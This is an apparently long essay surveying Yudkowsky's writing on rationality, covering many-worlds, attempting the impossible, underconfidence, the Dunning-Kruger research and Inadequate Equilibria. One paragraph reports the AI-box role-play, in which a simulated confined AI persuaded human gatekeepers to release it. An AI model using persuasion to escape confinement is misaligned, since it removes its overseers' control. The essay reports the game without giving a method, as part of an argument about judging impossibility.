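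In *The Dilemma*, Yudkowsky says that the rules of science favour the older account, because a new theory is supposed to win by making a new prediction that passes a test, and many-worlds makes no new prediction. But he thinks that probability theory favours many-worlds, because many-worlds needs no extra rule for collapse. He relies on Solomonoff induction, an idealised method that sets each hypothesis's prior by the length of the shortest computer program that generates its predictions. Each extra bit halves the prior. If the collapse rule took 20 bits to write, the older account would start out about a million times less probable than many-worlds, and experiments on which the two accounts agree could never change that ratio.

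Nobody can carry out Solomonoff induction, because no computer can find the shortest program in every case. People have to estimate simplicity by judgment, and a reader asked how this differs from the armchair reasoning that experiments were meant to replace. Yudkowsky took this danger seriously. He describes the demand for new predictions as a safeguard that scientists adopted because people who trust their own sense of what is reasonable tend to drift into fantasy. Without it, they could add angels to any theory they liked. Physicists still disagree about many-worlds, so the example illustrates his view more than it supports it.

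Other readers pointed out that the conflict arises only when no available experiment can distinguish between the rival theories. Yudkowsky was interested in exactly those cases. He told his readers that some questions matter enormously for the future even though nobody can test the answers yet.

In *No Safe Defense, Not Even Science*, Yudkowsky (2008) describes how his own mistake made him wary of relying on the rules of science. At 18, he felt safe as long as he made a new prediction and was willing to test it. At 23, he realised that his theory was stupid, and that the rules would have let him spend ten years on it provided he admitted the error afterwards. He concludes that no procedure can guarantee good reasoning, not even probability theory, which is harder to apply than those rules. According to a summary on LessWrong, one advantage of the mathematics is that people can believe they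 are following a verbal rule perfectly, but can see that they haven't done an exact calculation.

Yudkowsky noticed that many of the strongest rationalists he knew had grown up in a cult, or with a mentally ill parent, and had stopped trusting the people around them. He thought that losing that trust had made them better at judging strange ideas on their merits. Hanson answered that it produces a "high variance response", meaning that both the most rational and the most irrational people tend to have been through it. Yudkowsky's acquaintances were a poor sample for deciding between these views, since people who had become more deluded after the experience would seldom have joined his circle. Another reader thought that the essay gave too little weight to the disasters that follow when people think they can do better than the rules.

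### Trying and intending to succeed

The essays of October 2008 shift in subject from belief to effort. In *Trying to Try*, Yudkowsky argues that people who set out to "try" have given themselves a much easier goal than succeeding. Someone who wants to try to make a million dollars can meet that goal by buying a lottery ticket. If they had only one dollar left after lunch, they can even say they did everything their resources allowed.

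Yudkowsky advises people to aim at success rather than at maximising the probability of success, because they find it easy to believe that they have done their best. He recommends asking what the task requires, which may be three times one's life savings, before asking what one can conveniently do. A perfect reasoner would gain nothing from this advice, because both aims would lead to the same plan.

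*Make an Extraordinary Effort* adds that effort alone may not be enough. A desperate person may lift more than usual, but moving a truck takes a method that nobody taught them. Yudkowsky warns that unconventional methods are more dangerous than straining too hard, because a bad idea may blow up the truck and the bystanders rather than just tear a muscle. He advises breaking rules only for an overwhelmingly good reason.

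His main example is "Friendly AI", his name at the time for what alignment research aims to build. Many people had told him that work on it was futile because corporations would build the first advanced AIs for profit or armies would build them as weapons. He was surprised that they treated this as settled. He writes that if he had believed it, he would have looked for a way to change the outcome.

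### What "impossible" means

Yudkowsky (2008), in *On Doing the Impossible*, separates two uses of the word "impossible". Sometimes people can prove, given certain assumptions, that something can't be done, as when physicists show that no arrangement of gears will make a perpetual motion machine. More often people mean that they can't see any way to do it, which depends as much on their understanding as on the problem. After a year or two of work, the problem may look only very hard. One reader suggests public-key encryption as an example of something that used to look impossible. It once seemed obvious that anyone who saw a coded message and knew how the sender had encoded it could read it.

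Yudkowsky had made this mistake about AI. In 1998 he told a potential funder that his plan for a self-improving AI would take thirty years and an effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project. A year or two later he thought a small organisation could make a start, and MIRI grew out of that idea. He says the plan was entirely wrong, but that a year of thinking had made the problem look slightly less impossible. He had also ignored Friendly AI at first because he thought it was impossible. He later called this reasoning deranged, since not knowing how to solve a problem doesn't make solving it less necessary.

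This is why he had alignment in mind. He believed that human survival depended on it, and AI researchers kept telling him that it couldn't be done. In *Shut Up and Do the Impossible!*, he agrees that it is impossible in the second sense, so he suspects that anyone who proposes to make AI safe with only an ordinary effort hasn't understood the difficulty.

Yudkowsky wants people to keep every reason to expect failure in view and still intend to solve the problem. He doesn't ask them to believe they will succeed, since people who are sure of success may not work hard enough, but he also thinks that anyone sure of failure will give up after a token search. When people asked for his own chances of building a Friendly AI, he said he didn't know how to estimate them.

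Yudkowsky illustrates this with a role-play called the AI-box experiment. He played an AI confined to a computer, and his opponent, who stood to lose money by giving in, decided whether to release it. He won the first two games, for stakes of $10 and $20, against people who had said they couldn't imagine anything that would persuade them. Others then offered thousands of dollars, and he played three more games, won one, lost two and stopped. Observers on an internet forum had thought that nobody could win even once, so people's failure to imagine a way to do something can be weak evidence that it is impossible. But the game had never seemed impossible to Yudkowsky, so his three wins in five games are almost no evidence of how he would do on a problem that did seem impossible to him.

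### Those who tried and failed

The public rarely hears from people who attempt the impossible and fail. Suppose a thousand people each spend ten years on problems their fields consider hopeless, and ten of them succeed. The ten will say, truthfully, that they kept going when everyone told them to stop. The other 990 also kept going, but few people will ask them about it. Anyone who judges perseverance by the ten will greatly overestimate how often it leads to success.

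In the discussion of *On Doing the Impossible*, one reader reminded Yudkowsky that failure was the most likely outcome. Another argued that science began when some philosophers gave up on impossible problems and turned to ones they had some chance of solving, and that this eventually solved most of the impossible ones too. If so, attempting an impossible problem directly may take longer than starting with solvable ones.

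The best reply is that the case for trying doesn't depend on success being common. Yudkowsky writes in the same essay that most people should stick to the possible, and that talent only gives someone the chance to stake years of their life on an attempt. He also reports his own losses. In the example, the thousand people spend 10,000 years of work on ten solutions, or 1,000 years per solution. That would be far too much work for most results, but very little for preventing a catastrophe.

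The evidence that a problem is hopeless can be just as selective. If a problem looks impossible, few people will work on it, and the lack of results will seem to confirm that it can't be solved. It makes sense to find out how many people have tried, and for how long, before accepting that conclusion. In 2008 hardly anyone had worked on alignment, so the lack of a solution was weak evidence that none existed.

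These replies can justify an attempt, but they don't establish when to abandon it. Yudkowsky calls knowing when to lose hope an important skill but gives no rule for it. The calculation also leaves out harm to other people, like the bystanders near the truck. And it needs a rough probability of success, which he declined to give for his own project. Someone who puts that probability too low will give up too early. Yudkowsky wrote *The Sin of Underconfidence* about this kind of mistake the following spring.

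## Underconfidence as an error, 2009 to 2010

In *The Sin of Underconfidence*, from April 2009, Yudkowsky argues that studying human error can make people worse at judging themselves. Someone who has read dozens of experiments on overconfidence knows they should probably trust their own judgment less, but not how much less. They correct a little, wonder whether that was enough, and correct a little more, until they may be worse off than if they hadn't corrected at all. He says experimenters have sometimes seen people overcorrect after a warning about a bias, though he doesn't describe any of the experiments.

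He thinks that people in this position tend to underestimate themselves because modesty feels safer, an idea he developed in 2017 into an account of "anxious underconfidence". Overconfidence looks like pride and can end in public humiliation, while people who were too modest seem nice and are pleasantly surprised when they do better than they expected. The harm from excessive modesty is harder to see, because it consists of things people could have done but never attempted.

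His first piece of advice is to test the ability in question. His AI-box games had been tests of this kind. He found his limit by losing when the stakes rose, so he didn't have to argue himself into a higher or lower opinion of his ability. A simpler test that came up in the discussion was to see whether you can write a short program that works the first time you run it.

Tests can also reveal abilities that people don't know they have. One reader described a friend who saw a three-piece metal puzzle on a visit, thought about it at home that evening, and solved it within moments of picking it up on her next visit. She didn't find this odd, and nobody at her school had noticed that she was good at such things.

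Yudkowsky's other advice is to ask of any habit of thought whether it makes you stronger or weaker, as he had asked of humble thoughts in 2006. People who take more precautions and fail less often than they used to are probably getting stronger, while people who never fail because they avoid anything difficult are probably getting weaker. As a child, he noticed that his scores on practice maths tests were falling and that he had been erasing correct answers. When he decided to trust his first instinct, his scores rose above where they had started. He adds that he needed the test to learn this. A gambler on a lucky run also feels stronger, so the question is useful only to people who can check the feeling against some kind of score.

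### A mistake that prevents its own correction

Yudkowsky calls underconfidence a "stopping mistake", an error that keeps people from getting the experience that would correct it. If he is right, underconfidence can do more damage than an equal degree of overconfidence.

In pure forecasting, the two errors can cost the same. The Brier score, which forecasting tournaments often use, squares a credence's distance from the truth. If an event has probability p and a forecaster gives it a credence of r, the expected score is

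p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = p(1 − p) + (r − p)².

The first term on the right comes from the uncertainty of the event itself, so no forecaster can avoid it. The second is the penalty for having the wrong credence. Someone who says 0.6 when 0.9 is right gets a penalty of 0.09, and so does someone who says 0.9 when 0.6 is right. Under the logarithmic score, another common rule, the penalty is about 0.31 for the overconfident forecaster and 0.23 for the underconfident one. A forecaster who only wants a good score therefore has no special reason to fear underconfidence.

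Underconfidence has a different effect on people who decide what to attempt. Suppose a project costs 1 and pays 10 if it works, and a woman has a 0.3 chance of making it work. Attempting it is worth 0.3 × 10 − 1 = 2 on average. If she believes her chance is 0.05, she expects to lose 0.5, so she doesn't try and never learns that she was wrong. Each time she turns down a similar project, she gives up another 2 on average.

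An overconfident man believes that his chance of success is 0.3 when it is really 0.05. He loses 0.5 on average each time he tries. But ten failures in a row are about 21 times as likely if his chance is 0.05 as if it is 0.3, so after ten failures he has good reason to stop. This works only if he can survive ten failures. If the first would ruin him, he learns of his mistake too late, and Yudkowsky excludes challenges that could kill people from his advice.

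The woman could also correct her mistake without thinking any better of herself. Suppose she thinks there is a one in six chance that she has a talent for such projects, which would let her succeed 30% of the time, and that without the talent she would always fail. Her credence in succeeding at the first attempt is still 0.05. But if she will have twenty opportunities, succeeding at the first would prove that she has the talent, and the other nineteen would then be worth 2 each. The first attempt is therefore worth −0.5 + 0.05 × 38 = +1.4. She should try even on her own pessimistic figures, because what she might learn is worth more than the 0.5 she expects to lose.

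Researchers who study organisations had already described how such errors persist. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, named the "hot stove effect" after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that sits on a hot stove lid will never sit on a hot one again, but won't sit on a cold one either. People and firms repeat what has gone well and drop what has gone badly, so they discover their mistake when early results make an option look better than it is, but not when early results make it look worse. Denrell and March show that this produces a bias against risky and novel options, which an observer could easily mistake for a dislike of risk.

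The bias appears even when people sample an option less instead of avoiding it. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, gives the example of an option that pays zero on average, with a standard deviation of 1. A learner samples it twice, then takes ten more samples if the average so far is positive but only one more if it is negative. A learner who starts with an average of +1 will finish, on average, at about 0.17, because the ten later samples outweigh the first two. A learner who starts at −1 will finish, on average, at −0.67. Overall, 58.7% of learners finish with a negative average, even though they all calculate it correctly. Ideal Bayesian learners are right on average, but under similar conditions most of them also finish too low, offset by a minority who finish too high by a larger amount.

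This is good support for the idea of a stopping mistake. Even if Yudkowsky's readers have had no bad luck themselves, reading about other people's failures could give them the same low starting estimate. Denrell and March warn, however, that people who are slower to give up on options that go badly will miss fewer good ones but will also persist longer with options that really are bad. Someone who keeps retesting a weak ability will often only confirm that it is weak.

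### The evidence on self-assessment

The hot stove effect can explain why underconfidence lasts, but it doesn't show how common underconfidence is. The best-known research on how people rate themselves is famous for finding overconfidence. In *Unskilled and Unaware of It*, Kruger and Dunning (1999) gave Cornell undergraduates tests of humour, logic and grammar and asked how they compared with other students. On each test, the lowest-scoring quarter greatly overrated themselves. The figures for three of the four experiments show that the highest-scoring quarter underrated their rank.

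| Test | Students | Bottom quarter: actual percentile | Bottom quarter: own estimate | Top quarter: actual percentile | Top quarter: own estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law-school logic questions | 45 | 12th | 62nd | 86th | 68th |
| Grammar | 84 | 10th | 61st | 89th | 70th |
| Logic puzzles with cards | 140 | 13th | 53rd | 90th | 79th |

Kruger and Dunning think that the best and worst students made different mistakes. The best students on the grammar test knew roughly how many questions they had got right, guessing 16.9 out of 20 on average when the true figure was 16.4, but they assumed that other people had done well too. Several weeks later, 19 of them each graded five other students' tests and then raised their estimates of their own rank. The 17 students from the bottom quarter also graded tests but didn't lower their estimates. So the skilled students corrected their underconfidence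 once they had the right information, which came from other people's work rather than from a harder test of their own.

In the experiment with card puzzles, half the students spent about ten minutes learning how to solve such puzzles and then reassessed their earlier answers. Among these students, the bottom quarter cut their estimate of their score from 5.3 out of 10 to 1.0, which was close to the truth. The top quarter raised their estimated rank from the 78th percentile to the 87th. The training didn't make the good reasoners doubt themselves, which Yudkowsky feared might happen when people learn about errors in reasoning. A warning that most people are overconfident may be more likely to cause overcorrection, because it doesn't teach anyone to tell a right answer from a wrong one, as this training did.

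Critics argue that much of the pattern is a statistical illusion. Test scores depend partly on luck, so the bottom quarter will include some students who did worse than usual that day, and their opinions of themselves will look inflated. Lucky students in the top quarter will likewise look modest. To deal with this, McIntosh, Moore and colleagues (2022), in *Skill and self-knowledge*, gave 151 people one set of 48 puzzles to measure their skill and another set of 90, with a confidence rating after each, to measure how well they judged their own performance. Poor performers were appropriately less confident than good ones, and they used the information they had about their answers just as efficiently. McIntosh and colleagues conclude that the classic pattern reveals almost nothing about self-knowledge.

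Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths came to a different conclusion in *A rational model of the Dunning–Kruger effect supports insensitivity to evidence*, after repeating the grammar and logic tests with about 3,500 people each. They agree that part of the pattern needs no special explanation. People who aren't sure which of their answers were right should combine that impression with what they expected beforehand, and this pulls high and low estimates towards the middle. But a model in which low scorers are also worse at recognising their own mistakes fits the data better. In the best-fitting model of the grammar test, people with the lowest possible score misjudge whether an answer is right 45% of the time, compared with 35% for people with a perfect score.

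Recent studies haven't settled the debate over the Dunning-Kruger effect. *Revisiting the Dunning-Kruger Effect* (Adamecz, Ilieva and Shure, 2025) found the effect in nationally representative British data. *The Dunning-Kruger Effect* (Coutinho, O'Sullivan and Abuelenien, 2026) gave 383 undergraduates an English test and found that low scorers were highly confident in their right and wrong answers alike. By contrast, *They Know What They Know and It Ain’t Much* (Hall and Smith, 2026) tested a way to reduce students' overconfidence about politics, and its results suggest that the students were less overconfident than people suppose. *Study finds little evidence of the Dunning-Kruger effect in political knowledge* (Dolan, 2025) reports that people who knew little about politics generally admitted it.

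The top of the scale matters more to Yudkowsky's claim than the bottom. A student at the 89th percentile who puts herself at the 70th has guessed too low, but her estimate may have been sensible if she knew little about the other students. In that case she wasn't underconfident, but she would still benefit from Yudkowsky's advice because she lacks evidence.

Difficulty matters as well as skill. People tend to overestimate their scores on hard tasks and underestimate them on easy ones, which psychologists call the "hard-easy effect". Errors about rank go the other way, with people tending to underrate themselves on hard tasks and overrate themselves on easy ones. *The trouble with overconfidence* separates both kinds of error from a third kind of overconfidence, being too sure that one's beliefs are accurate. In *Overconfidence*, Collins outlines Moore and Healy's explanation of the reversals,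 which starts from people having imperfect information about how well they did and even less about how others did. Suppose a woman expects quiz scores to average 5 out of 10, and gets 2 on a hard quiz. She can tell that it went badly, so she guesses that she got 3. She also suspects that the quiz was hard for everyone, but with less to go on she guesses that the others averaged 4. If they actually averaged 2, she has overestimated her score and underrated her rank.

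This can keep capable people out of difficult fields. Collins reports that when experimenters let people choose whether to compete in a market, too few entered if the competition looked difficult. The Association for Psychological Science's *People Are Overly Confident in Their Own Knowledge, Despite Errors* describes research by Albert Mannes and Don Moore on a different error, being too sure of one's beliefs, which they found to be common and robust. The same person could easily be too modest to start a hard project and too certain of their opinions about it.

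None of these studies tested people who study bias. Yudkowsky based his claim that underconfidence is common among them on his impression of the aspiring rationalists he had met. He noticed less of it among those who had become famous, but confident people may be more likely to become famous whether or not their confidence is justified. The research makes it plausible that his readers underrated their standing on difficult tasks. It gives little reason to think they were also too unsure of their beliefs, and the essay counts against epistemic modesty only if they were.

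### The charge that Yudkowsky overrated himself

Some readers thought that Yudkowsky himself had the opposite problem. In August 2010 one of them, writing as multifoliaterose, published *The Importance of Self-Doubt*. Multifoliaterose had made both kinds of mistake. For years multifoliaterose had deferred too much to confident people, assuming they must have thought carefully, but had also believed for a period in high school in a divine plan to save humanity with multifoliaterose as its messiah.

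The essay defends the pride in admitting one's flaws that Yudkowsky had attacked in 2007. multifoliaterose argues that people do what makes them feel good and interpret new information in ways that flatter them. Someone who takes pride in self-doubt feels somewhat better about accepting bad news about themselves, so they have less reason to explain it away. Yudkowsky could reply that people may enjoy the self-doubt and never look for the bad news. Someone who felt proud only after changing their mind in response to evidence would satisfy both of them.

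The more personal charge was that Yudkowsky seemed to consider himself close to the most important person in history. A commenter had attributed this belief to him, and he had replied without denying it. multifoliaterose argued that nobody can have good reason to believe this without first doing something that visibly and decisively changes humanity's fate. multifoliaterose became less sure that Yudkowsky held the belief after a reader pointed to an essay in which he expressed doubts about his own abilities. According to a 2014 note, the post had needlessly negative connotations and its criticisms no longer applied to MIRI.

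One reader answered by separating the claims that lead to such a belief. Most are about the world: that humanity is in danger, that a safe AI is possible and would help, and that few people are working on it. Only one, that the person's work contributes something, is about the person themselves. Somebody could be quite modest about that contribution and still conclude from the other claims that their work matters more than most people's. In reply, multifoliaterose accepted that people working on the problem could credibly think their work more valuable than that of 99.99% of the population, but not that Yudkowsky could credibly put himself above everyone who had ever lived.

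Yudkowsky replied that multifoliaterose was trying to learn about the world from facts about psychology. He thought that Friendly AI required a theory of how a system could reason about modifying itself, and almost nobody was working on one. For that shortage, he wrote, "blame the world, not me." He argued that if no one may believe their work is that important, then either the theory isn't needed or nobody can know that it is. He considered this absurd, because the only way to find out whether the theory is needed is to think about AI.

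This refutes an absolute ban on such beliefs, but other readers pointed out that the argument against them also works as a matter of probability. Most people who have thought themselves uniquely important, with nothing visible to show for it, have been wrong. If one in a thousand is right, such a person needs evidence that favours their claim by a factor of about a thousand to reach even odds. Arguments about AI could in principle supply that evidence, and the reader who raised the point left open whether they did. Another reader noted that even if Yudkowsky was right about all the problems, other people would probably take them up once they became urgent, so his work might make less difference than it seemed.

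### When one person can harm everyone

Yudkowsky's advice to test yourself works best when you are the one who suffers if you fail. In *The Sin of Underconfidence* he mentions a theist who was said to have beaten the atheist writer Christopher Hitchens in a debate. Yudkowsky had asked to debate the theist and had decided not to prepare, because he wanted to know whether he could manage unprepared. Readers urged him to reconsider because, although he would learn something from losing, the audience would count the loss against atheists in general. One reader compared him to a musician performing in public without having looked at the piece.

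The danger is much greater when a single person can harm everybody. Suppose ten laboratories could each publish a method for making a virus more dangerous, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly deciding that publication is safe. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. If all ten become a little bolder and each one's chance of error rises to 10%, the chance that at least one publishes rises to about 65%. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this problem the unilateralist's curse. The outcome depends on whoever is most optimistic, so even people with fair judgment should hold back more than they would if they alone were deciding.

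A defender of the essay can answer that few of the things timid people avoid are like this. Someone who attempts a hard theorem and fails harms nobody else. Caution can go wrong in the same way. If ten people each have a veto over a good project, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly using it, they will block it 40% of the time. Where the curse applies, people can reduce the risk without becoming less confident in their own views. If the ten laboratories agree that none will publish unless at least one other also thinks it safe, the chance of a wrongful release falls from 40% to about 9%. It falls by less if they tend to make the same mistakes.

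Some people discussing *The Importance of Self-Doubt* saw a similar problem in AI research. Multifoliaterose, who wrote the post, thought MIRI should collaborate with existing institutions instead of trying to develop Friendly AI on its own. A reader who worked on the problem replied that openness was also dangerous, because the resulting tools might make it easy for someone else to build an AI with arbitrary goals. Multifoliaterose agreed that this could justify secrecy, but only if the people keeping the secrets had shown themselves to be exceptionally rational and scrupulous, and didn't think MIRI's staff had done so.

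## When institutions leave good ideas unused: the model of 2017

In 2009 Yudkowsky advised people to find out what they can do by testing themselves. But nobody can test every promising idea, and specialists have usually already thought of outsiders' ideas. In *Inadequate Equilibria* he offers a way to guess, before testing, where specialists have left something undone.

Yudkowsky starts from the reasons economists give for trusting stock prices. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander explains them in his *Book Review* (2017) with the example of a $20 bill on the floor of Grand Central Station. Anyone might find one there, but if the same bill has been lying there for a week, something must be wrong with it, because thousands of people would have been glad to pick it up. For the same reason, you should doubt that a share is obviously too cheap. Alexander points out that this reasoning, carried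 far enough, proves that nothing can be bad anywhere. It would imply, for example, that public transport in American cities is as good as it can be, because otherwise an entrepreneur would have got rich by providing something better. With his model, Yudkowsky tries to work out where this reasoning fails.

### Efficient, inexploitable and adequate

A price is efficient if you can't predict its average future change. Suppose a share has a 30% chance of rising by $10, a 20% chance of falling by $15 and a 50% chance of staying the same. The average change is 0.3 × 10 − 0.2 × 15 = 0, so you can't expect to profit from the share even though you know it is more likely to rise than to fall. Whether a price is efficient depends on what you know. If the company's finance director knows that bad news is coming, the same price is efficient for you but not for the director.

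Traders keep prices efficient by acting on their predictions. If they think a share is too cheap, they buy it, which pushes the price up. If they think it is too expensive, they can short it, which means borrowing the share, selling it, and hoping to buy it back later at a lower price. The selling pushes the price down.

Yudkowsky imagines a town with 10,000 houses for sale, where 20,000 buyers wrongly believe that prices can only rise and 10,000 professional investors expect a fall. The investors can refuse to buy, but nobody can short a house, so the optimists bid against each other until half of them give up. The price is predictably too high, but only people who already own a house there can profit from knowing this, by selling it. If a house were predictably too cheap, an investor would soon buy it. In this model, such a market therefore has many overpriced houses and few underpriced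 ones.

Yudkowsky calls a system inexploitable if you can't find a strategy that will knowably get you much more of some resource than other people get. The startup market can be inefficient but still inexploitable for money. When the photo-sharing company Color Labs raised $41 million, practically everyone on the technology forum Hacker News predicted that it would fail. They were right, and the company's team later went to Apple for $7 million. But nobody can short a private startup, so the forum's users earned nothing from their prediction.

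Fees and rules can have the same effect. During the 2016 US presidential election, a contract paying a dollar if Hillary Clinton won cost 60 cents on the betting market PredictIt, and one paying a dollar if Donald Trump won cost 20 cents on Betfair. Someone who bought both would pay 80 cents and almost certainly collect a dollar, a return of 25%. But PredictIt took 10% of profits and 5% of withdrawals. If Clinton won, these fees would cut the 20-cent gain to about 11 cents, and Yudkowsky's income taxes of about 37% would cut it to 7, even if he could deduct the losing bet. PredictIt also limited each bet to $850, enough for about 1,400 contracts, so he would make about $100.

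US law barred him from Betfair in any case, and he calculated that buying only the Clinton contracts would earn him little more than $30 on average. He argues that wishing away the fees and limits to collect the 25% makes no sense, because without them other traders would already have closed the gap between the two prices.

Inexploitability concerns a single resource, such as money or fame, while adequacy concerns the rate at which a system turns one resource into another. A medical system is adequate at saving 10,000 lives for $10 each if it has already taken the obvious opportunities to do so. It can be inadequate at this and still inexploitable in money, because many people compete for medical funding and few would get more of it by saving lives cheaply.

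An inadequate system may also be exploitable for a narrower purpose. Yudkowsky thought he could improve on the standard light treatment for his wife's winter depression because there weren't many specialists competing to help her in particular, but he didn't expect to get rich or famous from it.

### Why one altruist may not be enough

In Yudkowsky's simplified model of research, a project needs an academic to do the work and a funder to pay for it. Academics will take on any clearly visible project that brings them at least two citations (mentions in other people's papers) per day of work. Suppose funders care only about health and will pay for any project that produces at least one year of healthy life per $100. A project might produce 1,000 healthy years per dollar but so few citations that no academic wants it. A single academic who cares more about health than citations could then take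 it on, because funders would already be willing to pay for it. The next such academic could take on a project that produces 500, and the field would improve with each one who joined.

Suppose that funders want prestige instead. Yudkowsky measures it in "microHawkings", after the physicist Stephen Hawking, and assumes that funders will pay for any project that brings them at least 20 microHawkings per dollar. At that rate, somebody would spend $50,000 to associate themselves with Hawking. A project that would produce 100 healthy years per dollar, but little prestige and few citations, would go undone even if people noticed it, because an altruistic academic couldn't find funding for it and an altruistic funder couldn't find anyone qualified to do it.

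An altruistic academic and an altruistic funder could solve this problem by finding each other. If one in a hundred people on each side would make the sacrifice, and they met at random, only one meeting in 10,000 would bring two of them together. They would find each other much sooner if they could advertise. Yudkowsky thinks academia is far worse than a stock market at matching the two sides, and his conclusion depends on this. Anyone applying the model to a real field therefore needs to find out how hard it would be for such people to meet.

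### Moloch's Toolbox

Yudkowsky sorts the causes of inadequacy into three groups and calls the collection "Moloch's Toolbox". The name comes from an earlier essay by Alexander, who used the ancient demon Moloch to personify systems that nobody can stop, even though everyone hates them. Alexander took Moloch from a poem by Allen Ginsberg.

Sometimes the people who make a decision gain little from getting it right. Alexander illustrates this with invented scores for a central banker whose colleagues regard creating little money as responsible and creating a lot as reckless. If the economy booms, the banker scores 10 under either policy. If it collapses, the banker scores 0 under the responsible policy and −10 under the reckless one. If the responsible policy gives a 20% chance of a boom and the reckless one a 55% chance, the banker expects 0.2 × 10 = 2 from the first and 0.55 × 10 − 0.45 ×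 10 = 1 from the second. The banker therefore chooses the responsible policy, even though it is much worse for the country. Yudkowsky thinks incentives like these explain why the Bank of Japan created too little money for years.

In other cases somebody knows the answer but can't prove it to the people who decide. The standard example in economics is the used-car market. A seller knows a car is sound and worth $10,000, but a buyer who can't tell it from a bad one will offer only $8,000. Some honest sellers withdraw, so the remaining cars are worse on average and buyers offer even less. Yudkowsky argues that people who try to draw attention to a real scandal have the same difficulty, because so many others demand attention for bad reasons. He gives this as one reason American hospitals went on giving some infants a harmful intravenous formula.

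The stock market mostly avoids this problem because investors who pick shares well soon have more money to invest. Alexander imagines a law that bars anyone from investing more than $1,000. The few real experts would each buy $1,000 of an underpriced share and then have no further influence on its price. They could sell their advice, but frauds would sell advice too, and the share might stay underpriced indefinitely.

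Yudkowsky puts most weight on bad equilibria. A Nash equilibrium is a situation in which nobody can do better by changing only their own choice. His example is Craigslist, a basic website for classified advertisements, and an imaginary improvement called Danslist. Buyers want to be where the sellers are, and sellers want to be where the buyers are. With made-up payoffs, giving the buyers' first in each pair, the choice looks like this:

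| | Sellers stay on Craigslist | Sellers move to Danslist |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers stay on Craigslist | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Buyers move to Danslist | 0, 0 | 3, 3 |

Everyone would prefer to be on Danslist, but if everyone is on Craigslist, a buyer or seller who moves alone sees their payoff drop from 2 to 0. A buyer who thinks the sellers will move with probability p should expect 3p from moving and 2(1 − p) from staying, so moving makes sense only if p is above 0.4. Yudkowsky finds such cases especially frustrating because the better arrangement would also be stable. People would have to move together, but after that they wouldn't have to keep making sacrifices to maintain it.

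The editors of a few academic journals have resigned as a group to escape an expensive publisher, then started a new journal that the rest of their field adopted. This works only if the editors expect other researchers to follow, and such expectations can also hold a bad equilibrium in place. Yudkowsky imagines investors who associate successful founders with red hair. A startup needs several rounds of funding, so an early investor who backs a blonde founder will lose the whole investment if later investors refuse to fund the company. Every investor might know that hair colour is irrelevant and still turn the founder down, because each expects the others to do so. He reports that some venture capitalists agree that this is what goes wrong in their industry, while others explain it differently.

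### What an outsider can hope to gain

People who have just learned that an institution works badly often think they can beat it. Yudkowsky calls this the Free Energy Fallacy, where "free energy" means gains that nobody has taken yet. He imagines a system that is meant to cook omelettes but cooks terrible ones. A newcomer with a better recipe expects to take over, but if the system rewarded good omelettes above everything else, it would already be making them. The people in it are already working as hard as they can to get published, win grants and impress their colleagues, and a better recipe will help the newcomer very little with any of these.

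In *Against Shooting Yourself in the Foot*, the book's closing chapter, he warns that it is much easier to save yourself than your country. He suggests talking to people who have tried to reform American medicine, and gives the example of MetaMed, a failed firm that had tried to produce unusually good medical reports for individual patients.

He also gives rough figures for how often one person should expect to do better than the available experts. With years of work, someone might substantially improve on civilization's knowledge between zero and two times in their life. A few people will do it up to ten times, and anyone who claims more is a crackpot. About once a year, someone might spend a few weeks combining other people's unorthodox ideas into a solution that works better for them than anything on offer. Yudkowsky's lights belong in this category, as does a diet drink he designed over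 several weeks of research and months of adjustment, though it didn't help him control his weight. Much more often, people can choose a side in an existing dispute between experts, if they can follow the arguments and have good signs of who is more reliable.

He thinks choosing a side takes far less work than making an original contribution, just as it is easier to guess which of four runners will win a fifty-kilometre race than to win it yourself. For example, he read Scott Sumner and other economists who disagreed with the Bank of Japan, and watched for a while to see whose short-term predictions came true, instead of working out for himself what the bank should do.

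Scott Aaronson agreed, in the comments on his 2017 review of Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Inadequate Equilibria*, that choosing between experts is easier than becoming one. He compared this to the conjecture in computer science that P ≠ NP, which implies that some problems are hard to solve even though anyone can quickly check a proposed solution. Sudoku is a familiar example, since checking a completed grid is easier than filling one in. But checking a sudoku shows for certain whether it is right, while a spectator at an expert dispute may have to wait years to find out who was right, and some disputes are never settled. Choosing between experts can therefore be too hard to do reliably, even if it is much easier than becoming one. Yudkowsky concedes that many people who try it end up trusting faith healers.

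In *The Correct Contrarian Cluster*, a 2009 post, he had looked for ways to recognise the right experts. He guessed, without an experiment to cite, that people who think explosives brought down the World Trade Center are more likely than average to believe in homeopathy, because some people are generally more willing to hold unpopular views. Within this group he expected a smaller one whose members held unpopular views because they reasoned well. If someone has been right against the majority on several questions, you have some reason to take their next unpopular opinion seriously.

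It is difficult to choose questions that identify good reasoners. One of Yudkowsky's examples was the many-worlds account of quantum mechanics, which physicists still dispute. Anyone who uses it as a test will mostly find people who agree with him. A record of short-term predictions, like the one he looked for among the economists, is a much better test because it doesn't depend on his opinions.

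### Does the model help with choosing between experts?

Hanson reviewed the book in *Why Be Contrarian?* (2017), called it "really two separate books", and recommended the part about institutions. Experts compete to impress one another and their employers, so people who act for themselves can often do better than official advice. Road signs may send drivers to the wrong exit because officials want to please residents who complain about traffic, but a driver with a map can ignore the signs. Investment advisers recommend active trading too often, but their clients can buy an index fund instead.

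But all reasonable people could agree about road signs and index funds, so Hanson doesn't see how broken institutions can explain why people disagree, or why Yudkowsky's readers should expect to pick the right side when experts disagree. Readers would have to judge the matter better than the experts on the other side, not just better than the general public, to be justified in picking a side. Hanson notes that Yudkowsky offers no empirical evidence that they can.

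The two halves of the book are more closely connected than this suggests. Alexander observes that whether you should defer to a large institution depends a great deal on whether it is likely to fail. Suppose mainstream experts are right in 80% of their disputes with contrarians, and a reader who studies the arguments picks the right side 75% of the time, with errors unrelated to theirs. If she sides with the contrarians, the odds in favour of the mainstream fall from 4 to 1 to 4 to 3, so she should still think the mainstream is right with a probability of about 0.57. If she knows that bad incentives have reduced the mainstream's record to 60%, the odds become 1 to 2, and she should believe the contrarians with a probability of about 0.67. A good account of the institution can therefore change which side she should believe, but she can't learn from it whether she is right 75% of the time,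 and Hanson is correct that everything else depends on that.

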